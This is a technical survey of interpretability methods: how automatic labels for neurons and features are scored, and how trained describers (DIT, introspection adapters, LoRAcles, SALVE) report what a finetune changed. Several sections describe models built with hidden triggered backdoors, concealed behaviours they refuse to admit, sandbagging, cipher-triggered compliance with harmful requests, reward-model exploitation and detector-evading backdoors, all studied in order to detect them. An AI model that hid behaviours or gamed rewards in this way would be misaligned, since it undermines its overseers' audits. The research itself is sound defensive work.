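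Labels written from output evidence are worse at predicting when a neuron activates than labels written from excerpts. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a model use each label to write sentences that should activate the neuron and sentences that shouldn't. A label passed if the first group had the higher average activation, which a random label would achieve about half the time. Excerpt-based labels passed 85.6% of the time, logit-lens labels 71.2%, and labels based on both kinds of evidence 86.2%. The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers, and token lists can't express anything that isn't a word.

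Token lists can also help find texts that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never been active in a public collection of texts and wrote prompts from their token lists. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, the running sum passed between layers, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single listed token after the start-of-text marker. Ordinary text rarely looks like this, so these features might still be inactive in normal use.

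*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used both kinds of evidence on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks ("experts"), and a router sends each token to a few of them. The describer received 20 excerpts for each expert and the three tokens it promoted most at its peaks. To test each label, another model used only the label to write sentences containing a trigger word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the promoted word is "room". In most cases, the expert was among the top eight in its layer by contribution to the promoted word's logit. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the model uses only eight experts per token in each layer. However, on sentences written for other experts, the router did not select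 the expert 80% of the time, so the labels did help predict when it would be in use.

### Six scores and their blind spots

Researchers mostly use the following scores. Two of them rely on G = |2 × AUC − 1|. AUC is the probability that a random text with the described concept activates the component more than a random text without it. G is 0 when the concept makes no difference to activation and 1 when activation separates the two groups perfectly.

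| Score | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A model reads the label and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation with the real activations. | Labels that are too broad, if strong examples dominate the test |
| Detection | A judge decides which whole texts activate the component. The score is the share of correct answers. | Whether the label identifies the right token within the text |
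| Fuzzing | A judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are right. The score is the share of correct answers. | The context that the token has to appear in |
| Clarity | A model writes texts from the label. The score is G for these texts against random ones. | Anything else that activates the component |
| Responsiveness | A judge rates natural texts as clearly, partly or not expressing the concept. The score is G for the clear cases against the texts without the concept. | A second meaning that the label leaves out |
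| Purity | The ratings are the same. The score is the average precision: the share of texts with the concept among those above an activation threshold, averaged over thresholds. | Labels that are slightly too loose |

Simulation is the oldest of these methods and the most expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection and fuzzing cost between a fifth and a thirtieth as much, depending on how the simulator produces its predictions. They also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted their texts. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Feldhus and Kopf add that simulation depends on a second opaque model, so a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the label.

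Puri and colleagues, who introduced the last three scores in this form, found that labels with high simulation scores can still have serious problems. Among existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the top tenth by simulation score were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. In another case, a feature that was active on the expression "under someone's belt" was labeled "belt". The label was nearly right, so responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because sentences about belts don't activate the feature.

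A component with several meanings needs more than one score. Suppose a component is active on 1% of texts, half of them legal and half about football, and its label is "legal text". A model can easily write legal texts that activate it, so clarity is close to 1. If the judge rates texts at their natural frequencies, responsiveness is about 0.995, because football texts are a tiny share of everything that isn't legal. But only half of the most active texts are legal, so purity is about 0.5. The label "legal text or football" would fix this. It's less elegant, but Puri and colleagues are right to accept such a label if it covers everything the component responds to.

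G also ignores sign, so a label for texts that make a component strongly negative gets the same full score as one for texts that make it strongly positive. Using the absolute value makes sense for Puri and colleagues, who wanted to include neurons that encode a concept with negative activations. For a rank-one component with a different role on each side of zero, the researcher should report the sign along with the score.

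### Rare components and base rates

Suppose a component is active on 1% of tokens. With its label, a judge flags 90% of the active tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates, (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5%. Here are the results for 10,000 tokens:

| | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged tokens are truly active, or about 15%. In general, for a component active on a fraction π of tokens,

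precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are active. R, the recall, is the share of active tokens that the judge flags, and F is the share of inactive tokens that it flags. Balanced accuracy depends on R and F but not on π, so it would still be 92.5% if the component were active on one token in a million.

Switching to the F1 score doesn't solve the problem if the test sample is balanced. When the judge flags 90 of 100 active tokens and 5 of 100 inactive ones, its F1 is 0.92. With the same error rates at natural frequencies, its F1 is 0.26. Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, but they tested each label on ten active and ten inactive texts, which makes their scores about as lenient as balanced accuracy.

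Typical labels do worse than the one in the example. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and describes most of its labels as faithful on that basis. If a judge were 75% accurate on both activating and non-activating texts, and a feature were active on 1% of texts, only about 3% of the texts the judge flagged would activate the feature. That is three times the base rate, so the label would still carry information, but "active on texts like this" would be a poor summary of the feature.

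Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used neurons from vision and language models to test whether 18 ways of scoring labels detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. They started with the list of inputs that fit a correct label. In one test they doubled the list by adding random inputs that did not fit the label, which imitates a label that is too broad. In the other they deleted half of the original list, which imitates one that is too narrow. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

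Adding wrong inputs noticeably lowered the balanced accuracy for only 54% of neurons. For example, if a component is active on 1% of tokens, this change cuts a perfect label's precision from 100% to 50%, but its balanced accuracy only to 99.5%. AUC had the same weakness. Correlation between the label and the activations fell for 99.9% of neurons when the researchers sampled inputs evenly, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the strongest activations. OpenAI's simulation scores used the second kind of sample. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why labels with high simulation scores did so badly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

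Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, average precision and the intersection over union of active and flagged inputs passed both tests. On neurons with a known function, correlation was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones. These results depend on the sample reflecting how rare the component is. With a balanced sample, a researcher can still measure R and F, then put the component's real frequency into the formula. Near misses need a separate score because they would otherwise count for far more than their natural share.

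Descriptions of very rare components are still difficult to validate. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical autoencoder feature is active on less than 0.01% of contexts. For half of the flagged contexts to be right, F, the error rate on inactive texts, would also have to be below about 0.01%, which is too small to measure with a sample of 100 inactive texts.

### When the judge is wrong

Some of the 495 false flags in the example might be errors by the judge. Puri and colleagues compared several models' ratings of the same texts with those of GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model that many of these studies use, gave a higher rating to 6.6% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept. It agreed with GPT-4o on 44.8% of the partial cases and 79.3% of the clear ones. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, even a perfect label could appear to have a false-flag rate of around 5%. A model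 with one billion parameters agreed with GPT-4o on only 21% of the clear cases.

GPT-4o isn't always right either, so these figures measure agreement between judges, not accuracy. Puri and colleagues also warn that the describer and the judge may share biases. For example, a model might label a feature that responds to a topic in English text with the topic alone, but mention the language if the text were German. If the describer and the judge both treat English as the default, the scoring won't detect that the English label is too broad. Reading a few dozen of the disputed texts by hand is a quick way to find out whether the label or the judge is wrong.

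### Free prose against a structured language

A describer writing free prose can add details that the excerpts don't support. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small formal language works better. In the language, a symbol matches an exact string (`[:symbol color:]` matches "color"), a lexeme matches any form of a word (`[:lexeme color:]` also matches "coloring"), and a field matches anything in a category (`[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue"). A description can put these elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict it to a context. For example, "German nouns in recipes" would be `@{:context recipes:}([:field German noun:])`.

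They tested 100 features per layer from one autoencoder for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer. GPT-4o mini described each feature in three ways: with a prose prompt based on OpenAI's and 5 excerpts, with a prose prompt based on Paulo and colleagues' and 20 excerpts, and in the structured language with 10 excerpts. GPT-4o mini was also the judge. The average scores were:

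| Features | Description | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Prose (5) | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 | Prose (20) | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 | Structured (10) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Gemma, 16,000 | Prose (5) | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, 16,000 | Prose (20) | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
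| Gemma, 16,000 | Structured (10) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, 65,000 | Prose (5) | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, 65,000 | Prose (20) | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gemma, 65,000 | Structured (10) | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that structured descriptions are as accurate as prose, but their results consistently support this only for clarity. The better prose prompt averaged higher on the other four scores in every model, by 0.03 to 0.09 on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness and by 0.12 to 0.19 on purity. By their statistical test, which allows a shortfall of up to 5%, structured descriptions matched prose on clarity in every model, but on detection only for GPT-2 and on responsiveness only for the larger Gemma autoencoder.

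The language may not be the cause of the gap, because the prompts differed in other ways. The better prose prompt had twice as many excerpts as the structured one and marked tokens above 60% of the maximum activation, not 30%. The fuzzing test used each prompt's threshold, so it didn't test the two kinds of description in quite the same way. The judge also had to learn the structured language from a short explanation, and it sometimes misread an element. Using GPT-4o as both describer and judge on 520 GPT-2 features barely changed the purity gap (0.12 instead of 0.13), but this doesn't separate the describer's errors from the judge's. On clarity, the two prose prompts differed by 0.20 to 0.25, about ten times the difference between the better one and the structured language.

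The table also helps to explain why Paulo and colleagues found that features from larger autoencoders scored better, while Puri and colleagues apparently found the opposite. Between the smaller and the larger Gemma autoencoder, the better prose prompt's clarity score falls from 0.59 to 0.45, but its detection score barely changes. A plausible explanation is that narrower features are easy to recognise from a label but hard to trigger with new texts, so whether larger autoencoders do better depends on which score is used.

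The structured descriptions were shorter and more consistent than the prose ones. Their median length was 41 characters, against 139 for the better prose prompt and 55 for the other. When the describer received five different samples of excerpts for the same feature, it produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time in the structured language, and 0.0% and 12.2% of the time with the two prose prompts. Counting exact matches puts prose at a disadvantage, since differently worded sentences can mean the same thing, but researchers need exact matches to find duplicates among thousands of features. For example, two Gemma features in different layers both had the structured description `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, but their prose labels differed. Boggust and colleagues could also count the elements in each structured description, and they found that features in later layers needed longer and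 more abstract descriptions.

They also ran a study with 24 AI experts from their organisation, using 12 GPT-2 features that had accurate structured and prose descriptions. For each description, a participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers compared the strongest activation among the first three with the activation on the near miss. On nine of the 12 features, participants did as well or better with the structured description. One prose label included the detail that "expected to" often signals a prediction, and a participant wrongly used a sentence with the phrase but no prediction as a near miss. The structured description `[:field days of the week:]` led people to write single words such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature because it responds to weekdays in full sentences. Only about six people saw each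 description, so the result on nine features is suggestive at best.

### Four things to hold out

Researchers should at least score a label on texts they didn't use to write it. Oikarinen and colleagues insist on this, and Puri and colleagues drew the two sets of texts from separate parts of the Pile. Material can still leak from one set to the other, because web text is full of repeated licences, news stories and page footers, and two excerpts from one document share names and phrasing. It's safer to split by document and remove near duplicates first.

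Leakage also occurs when a researcher uses a score to choose between labels. Singh and colleagues generated five candidate labels for each of 54 text-scoring functions with a known meaning, and kept the candidate whose synthetic texts got the strongest response. This raised the share of correct labels from 75% to 88%. But the chosen label's score is high partly by chance, so on average it overstates how good the label is. The final score should come from texts that weren't used to choose the label.

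When Singh and colleagues wrote labels from texts in a randomly chosen dataset, which might have little to do with the function's meaning, the share of correct labels fell from 88% to 67%. The choice of texts also affects which components appear active. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of web text, 15% of the features in one large autoencoder were never active, but with text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% were inactive. A backdoor's rare trigger may likewise be missing from both the describer's texts and the judge's.

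Testing on held-out components matters when a researcher tunes the labelling method itself. Puri and colleagues adjusted their prompts on layer 20 of Gemma 2, which then scored best of the four layers they compared on clarity, responsiveness and purity. They also found layer 12 hard to interpret by hand, so some of the difference is probably real, but they acknowledge that tuning may have biased the comparison. Splitting components at random only partly solves this, because near-copies of a component often appear in neighbouring layers, as with "Advertisement". Holding out whole layers is safer. Similarly, Boggust and colleagues designed their language after looking through thousands of features in the online collection that also supplied their test features, so it may fit other kinds of component, such as pieces of weight matrices, less well.

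Held-out models provide the strictest of the four tests. A describer trained on components from a single model could label that model's other components well because it has learned what the model usually contains. This is less of a concern for an off-the-shelf describer, which has had little chance to learn the model's quirks.

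## Training a model to describe weight changes

A finetune can involve hundreds of components, like the 448 in the reasoning LoRA on Qwen. Even if each one had an accurate label, someone would still have to work out what they do together. Some researchers therefore treat the whole weight difference as a single component and train a language model to describe it.

Goel and colleagues call this task WeightDiffQA. Given a model M, a finetuned version M′ and a question about how the two differ, the describer answers in words. These answers are easier to check than neuron labels. Nobody knows in advance what a neuron does, whereas a researcher can choose an answer, finetune a model to make it true, and then see whether the describer finds it. The same procedure can produce as much training data as the researcher's resources allow.

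### Diff Interpretation Tuning

The method that Goel and colleagues propose, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), has four steps:

1. Pick a question and an answer, such as "What topic have you been trained on?" and "Harry Potter".
2. Have an off-the-shelf language model reply to a set of unrelated questions in the style of a Harry Potter fan.
3. Finetune M on these replies to get a model Mᵢ. Do the same for thousands of other answers.
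4. Train a single LoRA, the DIT adapter, that makes every Mᵢ state its own answer.

The loss in the last step is the usual one for next-token prediction:

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log Pᵢ(yᵢ,ₜ | q, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Pᵢ is the predictive distribution of Mᵢ with the adapter added, q is the question, and yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer for Mᵢ. Each adapted weight matrix is W₀ + ΔWᵢ + BA, and training changes only B and A. The question and the adapter are the same for all n finetunes, so only the weight difference ΔWᵢ can make the model answer "Harry Potter" for one finetune and "jazz" for another.

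Since the order of addition doesn't matter, we can also treat M plus the adapter as the describer and ΔWᵢ as its input. Goel and colleagues like this design because it needs no separate encoding of the weights. Changing a model's weights already changes what it writes, and the adapter may only have to turn that change into a plain answer.

### Finding a topic behind a trigger

For their main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one LoRAs, each with its own topic and three-digit code. One of them makes the model bring up American basketball, but only if the user's message starts with an "SEP code" that begins with 432. To keep the topic hidden, they penalized the KL divergence from the original model's predictions whenever the code was wrong or missing. They trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these LoRAs and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were new. OpenAI's o4-mini scored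 how close each answer was to the true topic, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the finetuned model for its topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Ask it 20 ordinary questions, then let o4-mini guess | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Ask for the topic, with the trigger | 3.28 | 4.09 |
| Ask 20 questions, with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |

The low scores in the first two rows mostly confirm that the hiding worked. The last row is a harder comparison, in which DIT does about as well without the trigger as the 20 questions do with it. An agent built on GPT-5.1 that could send its own queries to both the original and the finetuned model did worse than the fixed 20 questions. Raising its limit from 20 to 100 queries on Qwen3-4B hardly helped.

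The judge sometimes scored answers too high, giving 4 to "science" when the topic was "Unfalsifiable Claim". This matters little here, because 87% of DIT's answers on Qwen3-4B scored 5. Finetuning all 4,660 Qwen3-4B models used as training data cost about $75 at the rental prices that Goel and colleagues assume, and 1,165 models would have been enough for nearly the same score.

DIT also worked on triggers that the adapter had never seen. The score on Qwen3-4B was 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the message, and 4.58 when the character was at a random position. The adapter must therefore have learned something more general than how to spot a LoRA that responds to codes.

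It also transferred to LoRAs of higher rank, scoring at least 4.54 on Qwen3-4B for every rank tested up to 64. Results on full finetunes were mixed, with an average score of 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but 2.75 on Qwen3-4B, where 31% of the answers got the top score and 43% got the lowest. The full finetunes may have learned their topics less firmly, since asking one of them for its topic scored only 1.88 even with the trigger. But asking 20 questions with the trigger still scored 4.53, so the topic could be found. Adapters of rank higher than 16 did no better.

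These answers describe what a weight change promotes, but not when. Goel and colleagues tried training an adapter to state the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five models. They suggest that a model can name a hidden topic by activating some version of the behaviour, but would have to run its trigger detector backwards to name the trigger. They compare this to inverting a cryptographic hash and acknowledge that the explanation is partly speculative. Anyone who knew the format of these codes could try all 1,000 of them, but a real trigger could be any phrase.

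### News headlines

In the other DIT experiment, Goel and colleagues trained a new adapter to recover a sentence, in this case a news headline, instead of a topic. For each of 8,860 invented headlines, GPT-4o mini wrote 100 news stories that spread the headline's content over many sentences, and the researchers trained a rank-eight LoRA on those stories. On 100 held-out LoRAs, the adapter scored 4.22 with Qwen3-4B and 4.56 with Gemma3-4B.

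The advantage over simple methods was much smaller than for hidden topics. One simple method, in which the finetuned model wrote one news story and o4-mini summarised it, scored 3.65 and 4.11. Nothing was hidden this time, and the story prompt was the one used in finetuning. An auditor who didn't know that prompt might do worse.

Some of the wrong answers are fluent enough to be misleading, and a reader without the true headline couldn't tell which parts to trust. In one true headline, officials had diverted library funds to road repairs, delaying literacy projects. The adapter's version, which scored a 3, was that officials had delayed the road repairs. In another headline, a coalition got armed officers removed from schools, but the adapter's version was that the coalition got rid of school uniforms.

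Goel and colleagues then tried each adapter on the other task, and both failed completely. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on news finetunes, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on hidden topics. o4-mini converted the answers to the right format before scoring, so formatting doesn't explain the low scores.

This failure changes how to read the 4.76. The 100 test finetunes had new topics, but they came from the same recipe as the training ones, including the 270 questions and the learning rate. The adapter's success on them shows that it has learned to map weight differences to topics for this family of finetunes. An auditor usually has a finetune of unknown origin, and the test gives no evidence that the adapter would report an unfamiliar kind of change. Its output wouldn't indicate that it had found nothing, either, since every correct answer in its training was a topic.

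### Training on many kinds of behaviour

The obvious remedy is to train on more families. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this by building 682 finetunes of Llama 3.3 70B in eight categories, including odd habits, backdoors, harmful roleplay and deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging"). As with DIT, they trained one LoRA to make each finetune describe its own behaviour.

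They also added a second round of training to discourage invented answers. They applied the adapter to finetunes they had kept out of the first round, and had another model score each answer for accuracy from 1 to 10. They then paired answers scoring at least 7 with answers scoring at least two points lower, and used direct preference optimisation to train the adapter to prefer the better answer in each pair. This raised accuracy both on familiar categories and on new kinds of finetune.

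The tests extended well beyond the training categories. One used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit to it. An investigating agent using the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

Shenoy and colleagues also made nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but act normally on plain text. Each summary of the adapter's answers contained five guesses. The loss of refusals was among them in 57.8% of runs, and in at least one run for seven of the nine models. None of the summaries mentioned the cipher, so they described the behaviour but not its trigger, as with the SEP codes.

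Another target was a model trained to exploit the flaws of a reward model, which scores replies during training. The target had learned dozens of behaviours that the reward model favours. Over 100 questions, it described 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, it never said that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model. Each finetune used to train the adapter came with a description of one behaviour, so the adapter had little training in finding what several behaviours have in common.

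The training carries over to unfamiliar finetunes, but much better when their behaviours are of the kinds used in training. In experiments on Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues varied the number of training categories. On held-out behaviours of the kinds used in training, the share of correct answers rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench models, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped improving. Accuracy also rose with model size. With the same training data, Qwen3 models got 37.7% of held-out behaviours right at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion.

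More seriously, the adapter often reports behaviours that aren't there. When a model has none of the behaviours from training, the adapter tends to report one anyway, especially on the original Llama model. In one test, Shenoy and colleagues used two sandbagging models that human teams had failed to identify in an earlier exercise. The adapter claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these models and in 15.8% of its answers about comparable models that don't sandbag. That difference is a useful signal across many answers, but a single answer that mentions sandbagging is weak evidence.

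The adapter's descriptions also depend partly on the mix of categories in its training set, not only on the weights it describes. Adding harmless roleplay models to the training set cut the rate of correct reports on one group of misaligned AuditBench models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, even though those models' weights were unchanged. Shenoy and colleagues think the many examples of helpful behaviour biased the adapter against predicting harmful behaviour.

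Some evidence suggests that these adapters mostly bring out information that the model already has in usable form. A rank-one LoRA on a single layer of Qwen3-14B, which seems too small to contain a decoder for arbitrary weights, reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. The adapter also works less well on behaviours that were already in the original model, which fits this explanation. When Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on a model that already had a hidden behaviour, the model reported that behaviour 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% when they added the behaviour after training the adapter.

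### Giving the weights to a separate describer

DIT and introspection adapters run the finetuned model to get its description, so the finetune can interfere with the answer. A separate describer can avoid this by taking the weights as input.

Describing weight changes without training a model to do it is hard. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) applied the logit lens to the main directions of LoRAs trained to play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and read off the top words. For every LoRA, most of the game's command words ranked first for some combination of layer, direction and sign. With so many combinations to search, finding an expected word at the top of one list is very weak evidence about that particular LoRA. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model instead read a one-page summary of each weight change. It found the backdoor that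 the researchers had designed the summary to reveal in full finetunes of a small model. It missed most hidden rules of other kinds and found no backdoor in a LoRA.

*LoRAcles* describes the most ambitious trained version. A LoRAcle is a language model finetuned to take the weights of a LoRA as input and answer questions about them. To make its training data, the researchers train each LoRA on between 1 and 22 ordinary web documents and write questions about those documents, so nobody has to invent behaviours. For one LoRA trained on advice about cleaning aquariums and material on cloud computing, the correct answer lists both topics. Other questions ask for a short topic, a detailed summary or a particular fact.

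LoRAcles don't read A and B directly. Like the network that Han and colleagues trained, they receive the singular directions of the weight change. The model card for one *LoRAcle*, built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, gives the procedure:

1. For each of 48 layers, compute the 16 strongest directions for seven kinds of matrix. For matrices that write into the running sum between layers, these are output directions. For the others, they are input directions.
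2. Treat the resulting 5,376 vectors as a sequence of tokens, placed in front of the question.
3. After the describer's second layer, add each vector v to the activation h at its position, scaled to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.
4. Train a rank-256 LoRA on the describer to give the right answers.

The scaling in the third step discards the singular values, so the describer receives the order of the directions but not their strengths. The input also omits the sign of the weight change, because the procedure obtains the directions from products such as B(AAᵀ)Bᵀ, which stay the same when B is replaced by −B. A weight change and its negative therefore give the describer identical input, though one might make a model mention cats more and the other less. The description can only reflect which of the two is more common in the describer's training data.

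A good control in the card shows that the describer uses the weights. On 181 held-out LoRAs, the average loss on the correct answer's tokens was 1.80 when the describer received the right LoRA, 2.49 when it received random vectors and 2.68 when it received a different LoRA. The geometric mean probability of those tokens was thus twice as high with the right LoRA (0.165) as with random vectors (0.083). The wrong LoRA raised the loss more than random vectors did, presumably because it pointed to a specific wrong answer.

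This loss is an easier test than having the model write free answers, because the model predicts each token given the correct tokens before it. When the describer writes its own answer, it usually gets the subject and tone right but can attach the wrong name to an event. The card recommends treating the output as a summary of topics.

*LoRAcles* reports that performance kept improving up to 100,000 training LoRAs, and that the method gives the best results so far on AuditBench. A LoRAcle can sometimes state a trigger if it is defined by meaning rather than by an exact string. The describer is trained on web documents but can evidently also describe planted behaviours that look nothing like them, so it generalises better than DIT. However, the paper notes that LoRAcles tend to hallucinate and pick up only the most prominent changes.

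In *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder reports AuditBench scores for a version on Qwen3-14B. At least one of six answers was right for 48.2% of models, but only 13.1% of individual answers were right. The card presents the checkpoint that did best on AuditBench, which inflates its score there, and another evaluation with the same number of directions gives 35.7%. According to the card, grading against looser wordings of the true behaviours also raises scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. These scores aren't comparable with the 59% for introspection adapters, because in that test an agent could also question the model.

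In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested a describer on kinds of weight change it had not been trained on. The describer reads all the weights of a network, without an original model for comparison, and answers fixed questions such as whether the network has dead neurons. They trained it only on networks with ten kinds of harmless fault, then used its answers to look for backdoors. The AUC was 0.93 for a standard backdoor and 0.81 across four types, including a very faint one and one trained to evade detectors. The best hand-made statistic scored 0.93 on the type it suited but 0.45, slightly worse than chance, on the faint one.

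This is encouraging evidence that a describer can learn to detect a kind of change that was absent from its training data. But the networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and the describer only flags that something is unusual. At the setting that catches 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would have one.

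### Comparing predictions with Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* describes a method that needs only the logits of the original and finetuned models, so a researcher who can run both doesn't need a trained weight reader. The method runs both models on the same reference texts and subtracts one set of logits from the other in each context. It then collects the tokens whose logits finetuning raised or lowered most often.

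Changes in logits can reveal a finetune even on unrelated texts. Suppose finetuning a model on baking raises its logit for "oven" by 2 in a sentence about the weather. If the word's probability was 0.0001, it is now about 0.0007, so someone reading the model's output would almost never see a difference. The change in the logit is still large, and it may recur in thousands of contexts.

The simpler way to combine the contexts is to count how often each token is among the K largest changes. The other is non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes the table of changes as a sum of a few patterns with no negative entries. This can put tokens in separate lists if the model learned two unrelated things. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than earlier methods for comparing models, and an agent given its lists was better at working out what the finetuning was about. On models with planted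 biases, it identified more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions.

A token list is less convenient than a sentence, but it can't contain an invented event or a wrong name, because each token is listed because of a measured change. Someone still has to interpret the list and can make mistakes in doing so. The method also depends on the reference texts. It would probably do badly on the finetunes with SEP codes, because their training penalized the differences it detects, except when the right code was present. DIT has the advantage of needing no text that contains the trigger.

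### Searching for a prompt with SALVE

SALVE, by Hu and colleagues, searches for a system prompt that would make the original model produce the finetuning data. It does not use the finetuned weights. The method is useful when the data carries a trait that no reader would notice, as with data from Logit-Linear Selection.

In the main experiment, a model with an instruction to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls wrote 10,000 continuations of number sequences. If s* is that instruction, then the expected loss of the original model under another prompt s is

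L(s) = H + E[D(p(·|x, s*) ‖ p(·|x, s))]

where the expectation is over queries x. H doesn't depend on s, and the KL divergence is zero when s = s*. So with unlimited data, no prompt fits better than the true one. The difficulty is finding it among all possible texts. SALVE does so in three steps:

1. Put 128 freely adjustable vectors in the place of the system prompt and train them by gradient descent to lower the loss. The model's weights stay frozen.
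2. Ask the model to state its system prompt, which makes it put the vectors into words.
3. Build the answer one sentence at a time. In each round, sample 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, measure the loss with each draft as the actual system prompt, and keep the best four.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. With the recovered prompts, the model chose that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 4% with no prompt and 98% with the original instruction. Seven optimisation methods that don't ask the model to put trained vectors into words never named the animal. The sentence-by-sentence search contributed little here, since picking the best of many complete answers also succeeded in 18 of 20 runs.

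One of the failed methods shows why a good fit is not enough for a description. It found a gibberish string that closed 63% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the true prompt, compared with 76% for SALVE. But with this string as its prompt, the model named the animal only 9% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also tested SALVE on preference data selected to make models sycophantic or malicious. For almost every model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which an auditing model could usually guess the trait. On randomly selected data, the prompts were generic and the auditor almost never guessed either trait, so SALVE is unlikely to report sycophancy regardless of the data. Individual details in the prompts are less reliable. For example, one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data contained a promise to compliment the user, followed by an unrelated warning about carbohydrates.

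A SALVE prompt can describe the finetuning data perfectly and still be wrong about the finetuned model. Hu and colleagues found that SALVE recovered the animal just as well from data that had almost no effect on the model trained on it. Finetuning with the usual LoRA barely changed the favourite animal of two Llama 3 models, but training only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, did change it, so the trait was in the data. Someone who wants to know about the weights would have to treat SALVE's answer as a hypothesis and test it by asking the finetuned model about its favourite animal.

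## Training a model to describe activations

Goel and colleagues' describer could learn from planted behaviours, whose correct descriptions were known, but activations don't come with correct descriptions. A single activation may carry the topic of the text, its grammar, a partial calculation and a prediction of the next word. Researchers have found two ways to train a describer without known correct descriptions. They can use existing labels, such as those for sparse autoencoder features, or they can reward descriptions from which another model can reconstruct the activation, which requires no labels.

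### Small adapters on a frozen model

The simplest way to get a description of a vector is to put it into a prompt. The prompt asks what a placeholder means, and the researcher replaces the placeholder's embedding with the vector. This sometimes works without any training, but only if the vector has the right length, which differs from vector to vector. At the wrong length, the model's description is just as fluent but has little to do with the vector.

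Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, keep the model frozen and train a small function that adjusts the vector first:

f(h) = αh + b

Here α is a single number and b is a vector, so the adapter has 4,097 trainable numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. Such adapters were trained on sparse autoencoder features with automatic labels, and separately on topic vectors. A topic vector is the model's activation on "Tell me about [topic]" minus the average activation over almost 50,000 Wikipedia topics.

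On autoencoder features, the adapter cut the loss on held-out labels from 4.83 to 1.79. Learning α alone cut it only to 4.54, so most of the gain came from b. But b is the same for every vector, so it can't contain information about a particular feature. Given a zero vector, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. Much of the fall in loss therefore probably comes from learning how labels are usually written, and is weak evidence that a given label is right.

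In a more informative test, Pepper and colleagues replaced α with a full matrix for topic vectors. Of the resulting descriptions of held-out topics, 82.9% were closer to the right topic than to any other, compared with 0.04% without an adapter. The same kind of adapter overfitted badly on autoencoder features, with a loss of 0.64 on the training labels and 1.74 on held-out ones. The researchers point out that topic vectors mostly lie in about 200 dimensions, which limits how much a full matrix can memorise.

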